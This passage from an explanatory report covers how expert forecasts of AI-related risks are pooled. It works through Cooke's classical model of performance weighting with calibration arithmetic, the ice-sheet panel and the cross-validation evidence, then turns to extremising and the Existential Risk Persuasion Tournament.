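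In a biological example, whether the estimated harm reaches a real safety threshold also depends on whose estimates are used. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a six-parameter chain to estimate that certain AI capabilities would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion, the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The median estimates of eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five superforecasters) were a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 6,000 more expected deaths a year. At the same value per death, that is $50 billion, half the threshold.

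Righetti's death figures also appear to be medians, since the chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The estimate with AI is 14,000 deaths a year, ranging from 1,200 to 305,000. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, a common shape for quantities this skewed, its mean is about four times its median. The increase would then be nearer 50,000 deaths, or $400 billion. The reviewers' range is about as wide, so their mean would probably exceed the limit too.

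### Testing the experts

SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises beforehand, but weighted them equally in the simulation. With no data on real outcomes, Murray and colleagues checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This measures deference to the group more than accuracy, because an expert who is confidently right while the other eight are wrong would score badly. The analysts also planted three false estimates among the twelve that one expert was reviewing. The expert rejected all three, which is good evidence of careful reading but little evidence of skill in forecasting the effects of AI.

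o3 matched the virologists years before most members of the July 2025 epidemic panel expected, which gave an unplanned test of their forecasts. As a planned test in the later survey, Parry and colleagues scored their 77 forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, which served as seed questions. These included the results of the novice trial, where the median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed. The 15 most accurate forecasters were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists.

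These 15 forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the full panel. After everyone had seen the trial results, the medians were 0.10% and 0.2%. Selecting forecasters by accuracy thus lowered the pooled risk by 40–50%, enough to bring it below a limit of 0.25% before the trial results or 0.15% after them. Selection reduced disagreement much less, since the middle half of the most accurate group's estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

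## Weighting experts by test questions: Cooke's classical model

When Parry and colleagues reported the outbreak forecast of their 15 most accurate forecasters, they in effect gave those people equal weight and the other 62 none. The classical model uses seed questions to weight experts more finely. A formula turns each expert's answers to the seed questions into a weight, and the weights are used to calculate a weighted mean of the experts' probabilities. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the method in the 1980s. Its name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because the analyst treats each expert as a hypothesis and checks how well the true answers fit it. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe it as the best-known method that tests experts before combining their answers, and as "fairly demanding".

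### Twenty glaciologists and sixteen seed questions

A 2018 panel on melting ice shows the whole procedure. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 glaciologists how much the ice sheets of Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would add to sea level. Thirteen met in Washington and nine near London. Cooke was one of the analysts. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019) reports the results.

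The experts forecast each ice sheet's snowfall, meltwater runoff and discharge of ice into the sea for four dates between 2050 and 2300, under 2 °C and 5 °C of warming. They gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each quantity. An expert who answers 10, 30 and 90 mm thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 10 mm, a 50% chance that it is below 30 mm and a 5% chance that it is above 90 mm. The analysts excluded two experts who had misread the definitions, leaving 20.

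Each expert also gave percentiles for 16 seed questions from glaciology. An earlier panel on the same subject had a seed question on the average gain or loss of mass, in kilograms per square metre, of Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps in 2009/10. Hardly anyone knows that figure by heart, so the question tests whether experts know how far off their guesses might be.

### The calibration score

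Three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals: below the 5th percentile, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into these intervals in the proportions p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst compares p with what happened:

1. Count the shares s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) of the N true answers that fell into each interval.
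2. Calculate the relative entropy I(s, p), which is the sum of sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ) over the four intervals. It is zero when s and p match and grows as they move apart. An empty interval adds nothing.
3. Multiply by 2N.
4. Find the probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom exceeds the result. This probability is the calibration score, C.

With many independent questions, 2N × I(s, p) follows a chi-square distribution if the expert is calibrated. C is therefore roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

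For example, two experts, A and B, each answer ten seed questions. Four of the true answers fall outside A's 90% ranges, two on each side, so A's shares are (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2). The relative entropy is 2 × 0.2 × ln 4 + 2 × 0.3 × ln(2/3) = 0.311. Multiplying by 20 gives 6.2, and A's score C is 0.10. Eight true answers fall outside B's ranges, four on each side, so B's shares are (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4). The relative entropy is 1.363, multiplying by 20 gives 27.3, and B's score is 0.000005. B missed twice as often as A and has a score almost 20,000 times lower.

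| True answers outside the 90% range, out of ten | Shares | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.55 |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.83 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.10 |
| 6 | (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.002 |
| 8 | (0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.000005 |

The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, because a perfect score would require half a true answer to fall in each outer interval. Ranges that are much too wide lower an expert's score only a little, as the first row shows, but consistently overestimating or underestimating lowers it a lot. An expert whose ranges catch nine of the ten true answers, but who underestimates all ten, has shares of (0, 0, 0.9, 0.1) and a score of 0.003.

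Cooke scores the whole set of answers at once instead of adding up a score for each. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) gives the example of someone who says 50% for heads on each of 100 coin tosses. The Brier score for each toss is 0.25 whether it lands heads or tails, so this person gets the same score for 100 heads in a row as for 50 heads and 50 tails.

### Informativeness

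An expert could stay calibrated by giving enormous ranges, so the classical model also scores how narrow the ranges are. For each question, the analyst sets a background range, which is the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, extended by 10% at each end. The expert's informativeness on that question is the sum of pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ), where rₖ is the fraction of the background range that interval k takes up. The analyst then averages over the questions.

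If the background range runs from 0 to 200, an expert who answers 70, 100 and 130 has an informativeness score of 0.79 on that question. An expert who answers 85, 100 and 115, a range half as wide, scores 1.40, which is less than double. Cooke deliberately chose a measure that rises slowly as ranges narrow, so that experts could not make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

An expert's weight is C times informativeness, or zero if C is below a cut-off. The analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose expert A has an informativeness of 0.79 and expert B, with eight misses, has 1.40. Without a cut-off, A's weight is still about 11,000 times B's, so A has 99.99% of the total.

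The ice-sheet panel's scores varied even more widely:

| Expert | Calibration score | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 1.68 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.09 | 1.51 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 1.41 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 1.96 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 1.68 | 3% |
| The other twelve | 0.004 or lower | 1.45 to 2.44 | 0 |

Expert 3 was the best calibrated, but expert 14 got slightly more weight for giving narrower ranges. Together they had 58% of the weight. The lowest calibration score was about 0.00000001.

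Bamber and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.01, which removed 12 of the 20 experts. Multiplying out the published scores shows that these 12 would have shared only about 0.7% of the weight without a cut-off, because their calibration scores were so low.

### The forecast with and without weights

These are the forecasts of how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100 with 5 °C of warming, in centimetres:

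| Whose answers count | Mean | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 experts, equally | 86 | – | – |
| The eight above the cut-off, equally | 63 | 46 | 179 |
| The eight, weighted by their scores | 59 | 43 | 170 |
| Experts 3 and 14 only, weighted by their scores | 60 | 48 | 157 |

The first row has only a mean because the analysts calculated that version as if snowfall, runoff and discharge varied independently, which changes the spread but not the mean. The other rows include the dependence the experts described, in which a high value for one process makes high values for others more likely. The published headline estimate adds 7.6 cm to the third row for the rate of loss already under way in 2000–2010, giving a median of 51 cm and a 95th percentile of 178 cm.

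Most of the change came from dropping the twelve poorly calibrated experts, which lowered the mean by 23 cm. Weighting the remaining eight lowered it by another 4 cm. Performance weighting had a larger effect in the earlier panel, where it gave all the weight to two of nine experts and cut the mean forecast for 2100 under 3 °C of warming from 61.5 cm to 33.5 cm.

Experts who score well on the same test can still disagree. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, report that expert 3 expected 79 cm on average and expert 14 expected 43 cm. The 60 cm in the last row is 19 cm below expert 3's figure and 17 cm above expert 14's.

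Analysts pool the answers by turning each expert's three percentiles into a full distribution and taking the weighted mean of the distributions. To build each distribution, they spread 5% of the probability evenly over each outer interval and 45% over each inner one. Bamber and colleagues warn against averaging the percentiles themselves. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, averaging the ends gives 45 to 55, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. Adamczewski faced the same choice with the survey of AI researchers, where the options were averaging probabilities or averaging years.

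### Choosing the cut-off

According to Cooke, analysts choose the cut-off in three ways. They can use a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, as the ice-sheet team did, set it so low that every expert gets some weight, or optimise it. To optimise it, the analyst treats the pooled forecast as one more expert and scores it on the seed questions. The analyst starts with everyone in the pool, then removes the worst-calibrated expert and scores the pool again, repeating this until only one expert is left. The analyst then uses the cut-off that produced the best-scoring pool.

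Optimising the cut-off typically leaves one or two experts. For the ice sheets, it set the cut-off at 0.399 and kept only experts 3 and 14. Their pool scored 0.491, only slightly more than the eight-expert pool's 0.480, and the team preferred the larger group for its wider representation. The team then left out each seed question in turn to check how much the result depended on any one of them. The pool's calibration score was 0.63 with all 16 questions and stayed between 0.29 and 0.66 with 15.

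An optimised cut-off can also give nearly all the weight to an expert who did badly. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, reanalysed a panel on political violence in which all 15 experts had calibration scores below 0.001. A cut-off of 0.01 would have excluded everyone, but optimisation set it at 0.000023 and gave one expert 98% of the weight. Low scores are common. Of the 453 experts in the 45 published studies that Calleo examined, 75% scored below 0.05. An expert can therefore get a large weight by doing better than the rest of a panel that did badly.

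### Weights that change with the question

The ice-sheet team used global weights, which keep each expert's weight the same across all forecasts. The alternative is item weights, which use the same calibration score but replace the expert's average informativeness with the informativeness of their answer to each question.

For example, two experts with equal calibration scores and equal average informativeness each have a global weight of 50%. On one question, the first gives a narrow range that scores 2.0 for informativeness, and the second gives a wide range that scores 0.5. Item weights give the first expert 80% of the weight on that question. With item weights, experts can reduce their influence on questions they know little about by giving wider ranges.

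Cooke sees this as potentially better than global weights, provided that people give wider ranges where they know less. Anecdotal evidence suggests that they get better at doing so with training. On an AI panel, a specialist in language processing who has not followed computer vision could then give a very wide range instead of answering "don't know", and the analyst would not have to decide how to handle a missing answer.

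### Skipped seed questions

Skipped seed questions also distort the weights, because the calibration formula multiplies by the number of questions answered. An expert who answers 20 questions with ranges that miss the true value on eight, four on each side, has the same shares as expert A but a calibration score of 0.006. If the same expert skips half the questions and misses on four of the other ten, the score is 0.10, so skipping ten questions multiplies the weight by 17.

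To compare scores from different numbers of questions, Cooke puts the smaller number into the formula for both experts and leaves each expert's shares unchanged. Here both would count as having answered ten, and both would score 0.10. The adjustment discards some of the evidence about the expert who answered more questions. It also doesn't help if people skip the questions they find hardest, because their shares then come from an easier test. Calleo excluded anyone with a missing answer. In the ice-sheet panel, all 20 experts answered all 16 questions, so the problem didn't arise.

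### Does honesty pay?

Experts who know how the scoring works might try to exploit it, so Cooke wanted a rule under which they do best by stating their true beliefs. Statisticians call such a rule strictly proper. The product of calibration and informativeness has this property in the long run if the cut-off is above zero. Theory does not determine how high the cut-off should be. The concern about experts exploiting the scoring also explains why analysts don't just choose the weights that make the pool score best. Cooke reports that, on real data, such weights often bear little relation to how well each expert did, and experts might then tilt their answers to get the result they want.

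"In the long run" is an important qualification, because most panels answer only ten or so seed questions. If an expert's beliefs follow a bell curve and the expert knows them exactly, honest 90% ranges on ten questions give an average calibration score of about 0.44 and an informativeness score of 0.79. Greatly overstating confidence, by halving every range, cuts average calibration to about 0.12 and raises informativeness to 1.40, so the product of the two falls by about half. But slightly overstating it, by narrowing every range by a tenth, lowers average calibration only to about 0.42 and raises informativeness to 0.88, so the product rises by about 5%. That gain is small and disappears with enough questions, and few experts know their own uncertainty well enough to exploit it, so this seems a minor flaw in practice.

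### What seed questions about AI would need

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field, has a numerical answer that they can't simply remember or look up, and calls for the same kind of judgment as the real forecast. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for instance, the seed questions were about past changes in food prices and the real questions about future ones. Bamber and colleagues prefer questions about measurements due in the near future, but also accept questions about unfamiliar combinations of past data.

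Past data are a poor source of test questions about AI. Developers publish test scores as soon as they release a model, so an expert who follows the field may remember the answer, and anyone else can look it up. The question then tests memory. An older, more obscure result avoids that problem but describes a model that nobody uses any more. The earlier ice-sheet panel could still use a 2009/10 measurement of Icelandic glaciers as a test in 2012, but skill at guessing a 2023 chatbot's scores may be a poor guide to the accuracy of an expert's forecasts for 2030.

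The remaining source of test questions is results that nobody has published yet. An organisation that tests AI systems could hold back its figures for a few weeks while a panel answers, much as Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict a laboratory trial's results before showing them. The other option is to ask about the next few months and wait, but even these questions can become outdated quickly. In LEAP's question about the length of software tasks, METR's measurements had almost reached the panel's year-end forecast before the survey closed.

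LEAP's monthly questions already provide most of what the classical model requires. Its experts give 25th and 75th percentiles instead of 5th and 95th, so the target shares would be p = (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The same formula applies but separates experts less sharply. If all ten true answers fall outside an expert's 25th–75th percentile range, five on each side, the calibration score is 0.003. The same misses with 5th–95th percentile ranges would give a score of less than one in a billion.

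Analysts would also need more seed questions than usual. Cooke says that ten seed questions can reveal only large differences between experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes that seed questions take up experts' time, and each expert on SaferAI's cyber panel already had to make 50 estimates.

The last difficulty is that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent, but AI results tend to move together. If progress is unexpectedly fast one year, test scores in maths, coding and biology may all come out above everyone's median, and the calibration score then counts one surprise as many errors. In Calleo's simulations of this kind of dependence, the calibration score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, instead of the expected 5% or so.

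Calleo's correction replaces the number of questions with a smaller effective number. In the political violence study, 21 questions on terrorism and conflict in various regions and periods carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. For the expert who underestimated all ten true answers, reducing the effective number from ten to five raises the calibration score from 0.003 to 0.07, enough to pass a cut-off of 0.01 or 0.05. The correction makes the score fairer, but it did not make the pooled forecast more accurate in the simulations. An analyst could instead choose more varied questions, such as chip prices, the number of companies using AI and the results of trials with human participants. These depend less on a single trend, but predicting chip prices is also less like judging when AI will match human workers.

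## Whether performance weighting improves forecasts

Performance weighting usually beats equal weighting on questions that weren't used to set the weights. The gain is much smaller than on the seed questions and comes from narrower ranges, while calibration tends to get worse. Most of the evidence comes from a public collection of panels that used the classical model. Cooke and Louis Goossens of Delft University of Technology published the data from the first 45 panels in 2008, and other researchers have tested those panels and newer ones.

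### How often experts fail the test

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 panels from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The subjects included volcanoes, antibiotic resistance and food prices after Brexit, but not AI. The supplement, *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, shows that only 140 of the 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05, about the same share as Calleo found. If all 530 had been perfectly calibrated, about 500 would have scored above 0.05.

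Colson and Cooke had already studied 33 of these panels in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). The best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, partly because the scoring formula penalizes extra misses very heavily. In seven of the panels, even the best expert scored below 0.05.

Averaging corrects much of this overconfidence. Most individual experts scored below 0.05, but the equally weighted pool did so in only one of the 33 panels. When overconfident experts put their narrow ranges in different places, the pooled range is wide and usually contains the true answer. Equal weighting is therefore hard to beat on calibration, but the pooled ranges can be too wide to be useful.

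### Why the seed questions flatter the method

Colson and Cooke compared performance weighting with equal weighting in the 33 panels, using a combined score that multiplies calibration by informativeness. On the seed questions that set the weights, performance weighting scored higher in 32 panels, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high as equal weighting's.

Scoring a performance-weighted pool on the questions used to set its weights gives it an unfair advantage. The weights favour experts who did well on those questions, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the pool its best score on them. Some of the experts with high weights were simply lucky. Suppose ten experts are all perfectly calibrated and answer many seed questions. Chance alone will spread their scores evenly between 0 and 1, so the highest score will average about 0.91. The expert who got it will average 0.50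 on new questions.

Ideally, researchers would score the pools against the outcomes of the real forecasts, but those outcomes are rarely known in time. Instead, they split the seed questions into a training set for calculating the weights and a test set for scoring the pools.

### Leaving out one question at a time

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, was the first to ask how Cooke's method performs on questions outside the training set. Clemen removed one seed question, recalculated the weights from the others, predicted its answer using the new weights, and repeated this for every question. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reports that performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of Clemen's 14 panels. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least nine panels by chance about 21% of the time.

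Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same design on more panels. In 2008 they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 panels, but in 2009, with 40 panels, the advantage was no longer significant. In the later paper, *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, they questioned whether seed questions are worth the extra effort. They also found that both kinds of pool did significantly better than the best single expert.

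The first of Cooke's two objections to these studies is about the data. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, compares the combined scores in the 2008 analysis with those in the original studies. For a panel on space debris, the performance-weighted pool scored 0.000006 in the 2008 analysis but 0.25 in the original study. The error went the other way for a panel on sulphur trioxide, which scored 2.53 instead of 0.55.

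The second objection is that testing by leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Experts who got the omitted question wrong gain weight because that error no longer counts, and the analyst then tests the pool on that same question.

Cooke illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The analyst weights the experts by how probable they made the results, so each gets half the weight and the pool gives heads 50%. If one tail is left out, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the pool gives heads 68% and the missing tail only 32%. Likewise, if a head is left out, the pool gives it 32%. Over all ten tosses, the leave-one-out forecasts give the actual results only about 1% of the probability that equal weighting gives them, although performance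 weighting and equal weighting would both give heads 50% on the next toss.

The coin example is a worst case because the tosses split evenly. With eight heads and two tails, leaving out one toss at a time would make weighting look about seven times better than equal weighting, even if the coin were fair. If a score is a sum over questions, these errors cancel out on average over many samples. The calibration score isn't such a sum, so Cooke may well be right that there is a bias, but we can't tell from the coin example how large it is in real panels.

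Leaving out one seed question can change the weights a lot. In a panel of eight experts on how pollution spreads through the air, one expert had 77% of the weight when the analysts used all 23 seed questions. With one question removed, that expert's share ranged from 41% to 100%, depending on the question.

### Holding out more questions

In *Response to discussants*, Cooke (2008) tried a larger split on 13 panels that each had at least 16 seed questions. The first half of the questions set the weights for predicting the second half, and then the halves swapped roles, which gave 26 runs. In the published scores, performance weighting was better calibrated in 13 runs, worse in seven and level in six, and it was more informative in 22.

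In 2014 Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tested every possible split of the seed questions into training and test sets. A panel with ten seed questions has 1,022 such splits, ranging from one training question and nine test questions to nine training questions and one test question. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in the code and ran it on their 33 newer panels. They based their main result on splits with 80% of the questions in the training set, because smaller training sets gave unstable weights. Cooke and colleagues then extended the analysis to 49 panels.

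The last column of this table counts the cases in which performance weighting had the higher combined score.

| Test | Panels | Questions held out | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | 9 of 14 |
| Lin and Cheng | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Cooke, 2008 | 13 | Half | 20 of 26 runs |
| Eggstaff and co-authors | 62 | Every possible split | 45 of 62 |
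| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 20% | 26 of 33 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 49 | 20% | 42 of 49 |

The rows are not independent, because the 49 panels in the last row include the 33 in the row above. If the results for those 33 stayed the same, performance weighting won in all 16 new panels. Some of the 62 panels in Eggstaff's test were parts of one larger panel. Colson and Cooke removed these and any that overlapped with their own set. Performance weighting was ahead in 31 of the remaining 40.

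These results are very unlikely to be luck. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win at least 26 of 33 panels only about once in a thousand tries. But its combined score was typically only 1.4 times that of equal weighting, compared with 3.4 times on the questions that set the weights.

### Narrower ranges that miss more often

Performance weighting was worse calibrated than equal weighting in the held-out tests, with an average calibration score of 0.43 across the 49 panels, compared with 0.54. In the 33-panel study, it was about twice as informative, which corresponds to ranges roughly half as wide. Multiplying the calibration ratio (0.43 / 0.54) by the twofold gain in informativeness gives about 1.6, close to the typical advantage of 1.63 in the combined score that Cooke and colleagues report.

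Cooke and colleagues conclude that performance weighting makes forecasts much more informative without sacrificing calibration. That seems too generous, because overconfidence is hard to detect with a small test set. If a panel has ten seed questions and eight are used to set the weights, only two remain for the test. On two questions, a perfectly calibrated pool has an average calibration score of 0.56, while an overconfident pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time averages 0.33. If the overconfident pool were twice as informative as the calibrated one, it would have a higher combined score, 0.65 versus 0.56.

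With five test questions, the overconfident pool would score slightly lower. Cooke simulated this case and got average calibration scores of 0.50 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster and 0.23 for the overconfident one. Doubling 0.23 gives 0.46, which is still below 0.50.

By the same arithmetic, if tests have two or three questions and misses are spread evenly above and below the ranges, an average of 0.43 is roughly the score of a pool whose 90% ranges contain the truth three-quarters of the time, and 0.54 that of a pool whose ranges contain it nearly nine-tenths of the time. On this estimate, performance weighting halves the width of the ranges but makes them miss the truth about twice as often.

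In Eggstaff's test, the performance-weighted pool's median was closer to the true answer than the equally weighted pool's in 74% of cases, so performance weighting would probably help someone who needs a central estimate. A regulator who needs to know how bad an outcome could plausibly be has more reason to prefer the equally weighted pool's wider ranges.

For central estimates, pooling the experts' full distributions matters more than weighting the experts by performance. Cooke and colleagues found that the unweighted average of the experts' medians typically had errors 1.65 times as large as those of a performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted pool. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%. That figure is probably too high, because the comparison used the same seed questions that set the weights.

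In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. A few high guesses pulled the average of their medians up to 533, but the medians of both pooled distributions were close to 200.

### Panels where the weights did worse

Scores on the seed questions can be misleading. In a panel on surgical procedures, performance weighting had a combined score of 0.61 on those questions, compared with 0.36 for equal weighting. But when 80% of the questions were used for training, its score on the held-out questions was less than half that of equal weighting.

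Performance weighting also did worse on the earlier of the two ice-sheet panels, where its held-out score was 12% lower. The weights had cut that panel's average forecast for 2100 by almost half, so the evidence for the lower forecast is weaker than the method's overall record suggests.

Performance weighting had the largest advantage over equal weighting in panels with at least one well-calibrated expert. In the 49-panel study, its combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weighting when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times otherwise. The number of experts and seed questions made little difference. Colson and Cooke suggest running the held-out test within each new study and considering equal weights if performance weighting does worse.

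That test measures how well the method works on average across many sets of weights, so a good result doesn't validate the exact weights in the published forecast. For the 2018 ice-sheet panel, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight experts got some weight in at least one of these splits, and seven of them got 0% in some splits and 100% in others. Few of the resulting sets of weights were close to the final one.

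### The case for equal weights

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe challenged the classical model in *Risk Analysis* in 2015, arguing that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because it is hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. A reliable measure would give an expert a similar score on a second test, and a valid one would capture the knowledge needed for the real forecast.

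Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experimental evidence can settle the question.

Cooke and colleagues later tested the doubt about reliability using what they call the random expert hypothesis, which holds that experts' scores differ only because of luck, such as tiredness or a question that happened to suit them. The researchers shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that a "scrambled expert" had one real expert's answer to the first seed question, another's to the second, and so on. If the hypothesis were true, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones.

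If experts' scores differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have been higher than 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 panels, but this happened in 20. Real panels score higher because misses are concentrated among certain experts, which leaves the others with good scores, while shuffling spreads the misses over everyone. The estimates also suggest that luck could fully explain the results in about a fifth of the panels.

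The scrambled panels reproduced the lowest scores less easily than the highest, so the evidence that some experts are consistently bad at this task is stronger than the evidence that some are consistently excellent. This supports dropping the worst experts more than it supports giving most of the weight to the best one or two.

Cooke and colleagues go further and argue that rejecting the random expert hypothesis refutes the claim that equal weighting is at least as good as performance weighting. This doesn't follow. If one expert always overestimates by 20% and another always underestimates by 10%, the second is consistently better, but the average of their estimates is only 5% too high, which is closer than either expert's estimate.

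The shuffling test also doesn't address the doubt about validity, because it compares seed questions only with other seed questions, and the held-out tests have the same limitation. A habit of giving ranges that are too narrow may carry over to any subject, in which case seed questions would be a valid test of it. Knowledge of a subject is less likely to carry over. A useful experiment would give the same experts several sets of questions with known answers, some close to the seed questions and others further away in subject or time, and measure how quickly the advantage of weighting fades with that distance.

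### Weighting in forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments can test people on far more questions than a panel of busy specialists could answer. The best-known is a multi-year tournament on current events run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won it, partly by identifying superforecasters among more than 3,000 participants. Colson and Cooke point out that this selection in effect gives 98% of the participants no weight, and they count it as support for performance weighting. But the participants were members of the public who forecast events, whereas the classical model's panels are specialists who estimate scientific quantities.

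Luck affects the choice of forecasters more when it is based on few questions. Parry and colleagues picked their 15 most accurate forecasters using only 12 questions, some of them about the same laboratory trial. Choosing the 15 on half of the questions and scoring them on the other half would show how much of their advantage in accuracy remains.

Tournament organisers can also give more weight to recent forecasts. Suppose one person gave an event a 20% chance two months ago, another gave it 40% a month ago and a third gives it 70% today. Their plain average is 43%. If a forecast loses half its weight every month, the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the average rises to 54%. This improves the forecast if the later forecasters had seen new information. If nothing has changed, it reduces the benefit of averaging by relying mostly on one person.

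David Budescu and Eva Chen proposed weighting people by how much they contribute to the group. The analyst calculates the group's score with and without each person. Suppose three people give an event chances of 90%, 80% and 30%, and it happens. Their mean of 67% has a Brier score of 0.11. Without the third person, the mean would be 85% and the score 0.02, so that person made the group's forecast worse. Without the first, the mean would be 55% and the score 0.20, so that person improved it. The analyst averages these differences over many questions, drops everyone with a negative average and weights the others by their average contribution.

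A person's contribution can differ greatly from their own accuracy. If all three people had said 95%, each would have had an excellent Brier score, but removing any one of them would have left the group's forecast unchanged, so none would have gained weight. Budescu and Chen found that their method was more accurate than equal weighting on forecasts of current events. Like the classical model, their method can reward luck, so it also needs testing on new questions.

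### Pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%

Extremising corrects the pooled forecast without changing any expert's weight. It multiplies the forecast's log-odds by a factor a above 1, so a pooled probability p becomes pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ). With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 70% becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, and a forecast of 50% stays at 50%.

The right value of a depends on how much evidence the experts share. Suppose two experts start at 50% and each moves to 70%. If they saw separate evidence, the correct combined forecast is 84%, so a should be 2. If they saw the same evidence, the combined forecast should stay at 70%, so a should be 1. Extremising to 84% in that case would raise the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23. Forecasts from AI researchers who have read the same papers may therefore need less extremising than those of the geopolitical forecasters whom Satopää and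 colleagues studied, or none at all.

Extremising can also push a forecast in the wrong direction, because the formula treats 50% as the starting point. Suppose two experts both think an event has a 1% chance, and each then sees separate evidence that raises it to 5%. Both pieces of evidence together justify a forecast of about 21%. Extremising the pooled 5% with a = 2 lowers it to 0.3%, below the experts' original 1%. An analyst can avoid this by pushing the forecast away from the experts' starting point instead of from 50%, but has to know that starting point.

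This is a serious problem for estimates of AI risk, which are often small. The median outbreak risk from Parry and colleagues' full panel was 0.3%, and extremising it with a = 1.5 would lower it to about 0.02%. The experts may have started well below 0.3% and raised their estimates because of what they know about AI and biology, in which case extremising would undo most of that increase.

For forecasts of when something will happen, extremising doesn't change the 50% date but narrows the range around it. With a = 1.5, the LEAP panel's overall chance of AGI by 2039 falls from 20% to 11%, and its chance by 2100 rises from 80% to 89%. Analysts would normally estimate a from a panel's earlier forecasts of the same kind, but none of the panel's forecasts for those years has resolved yet.

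## Superforecasters and domain experts: the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most evidence on performance weighting comes from subjects other than AI. The closest to a direct test on AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on one of the threats. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', so a pooled estimate depends on the weight given to each group.

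### Four months of forecasts and arguments

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Only about 30 of the experts were AI specialists.

The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then debated online in groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate, and everyone forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

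The organisers paid prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that helped other people forecast better. Accuracy is difficult to reward on a question about 2100, so for years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what the other superforecasters and experts will say, and those who come closest score best. If the experts' median is 3%, someone who predicted 2.5% does well, whatever that person thinks the real risk is.

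These were the median forecasts for AI at the end:

| Event and date | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
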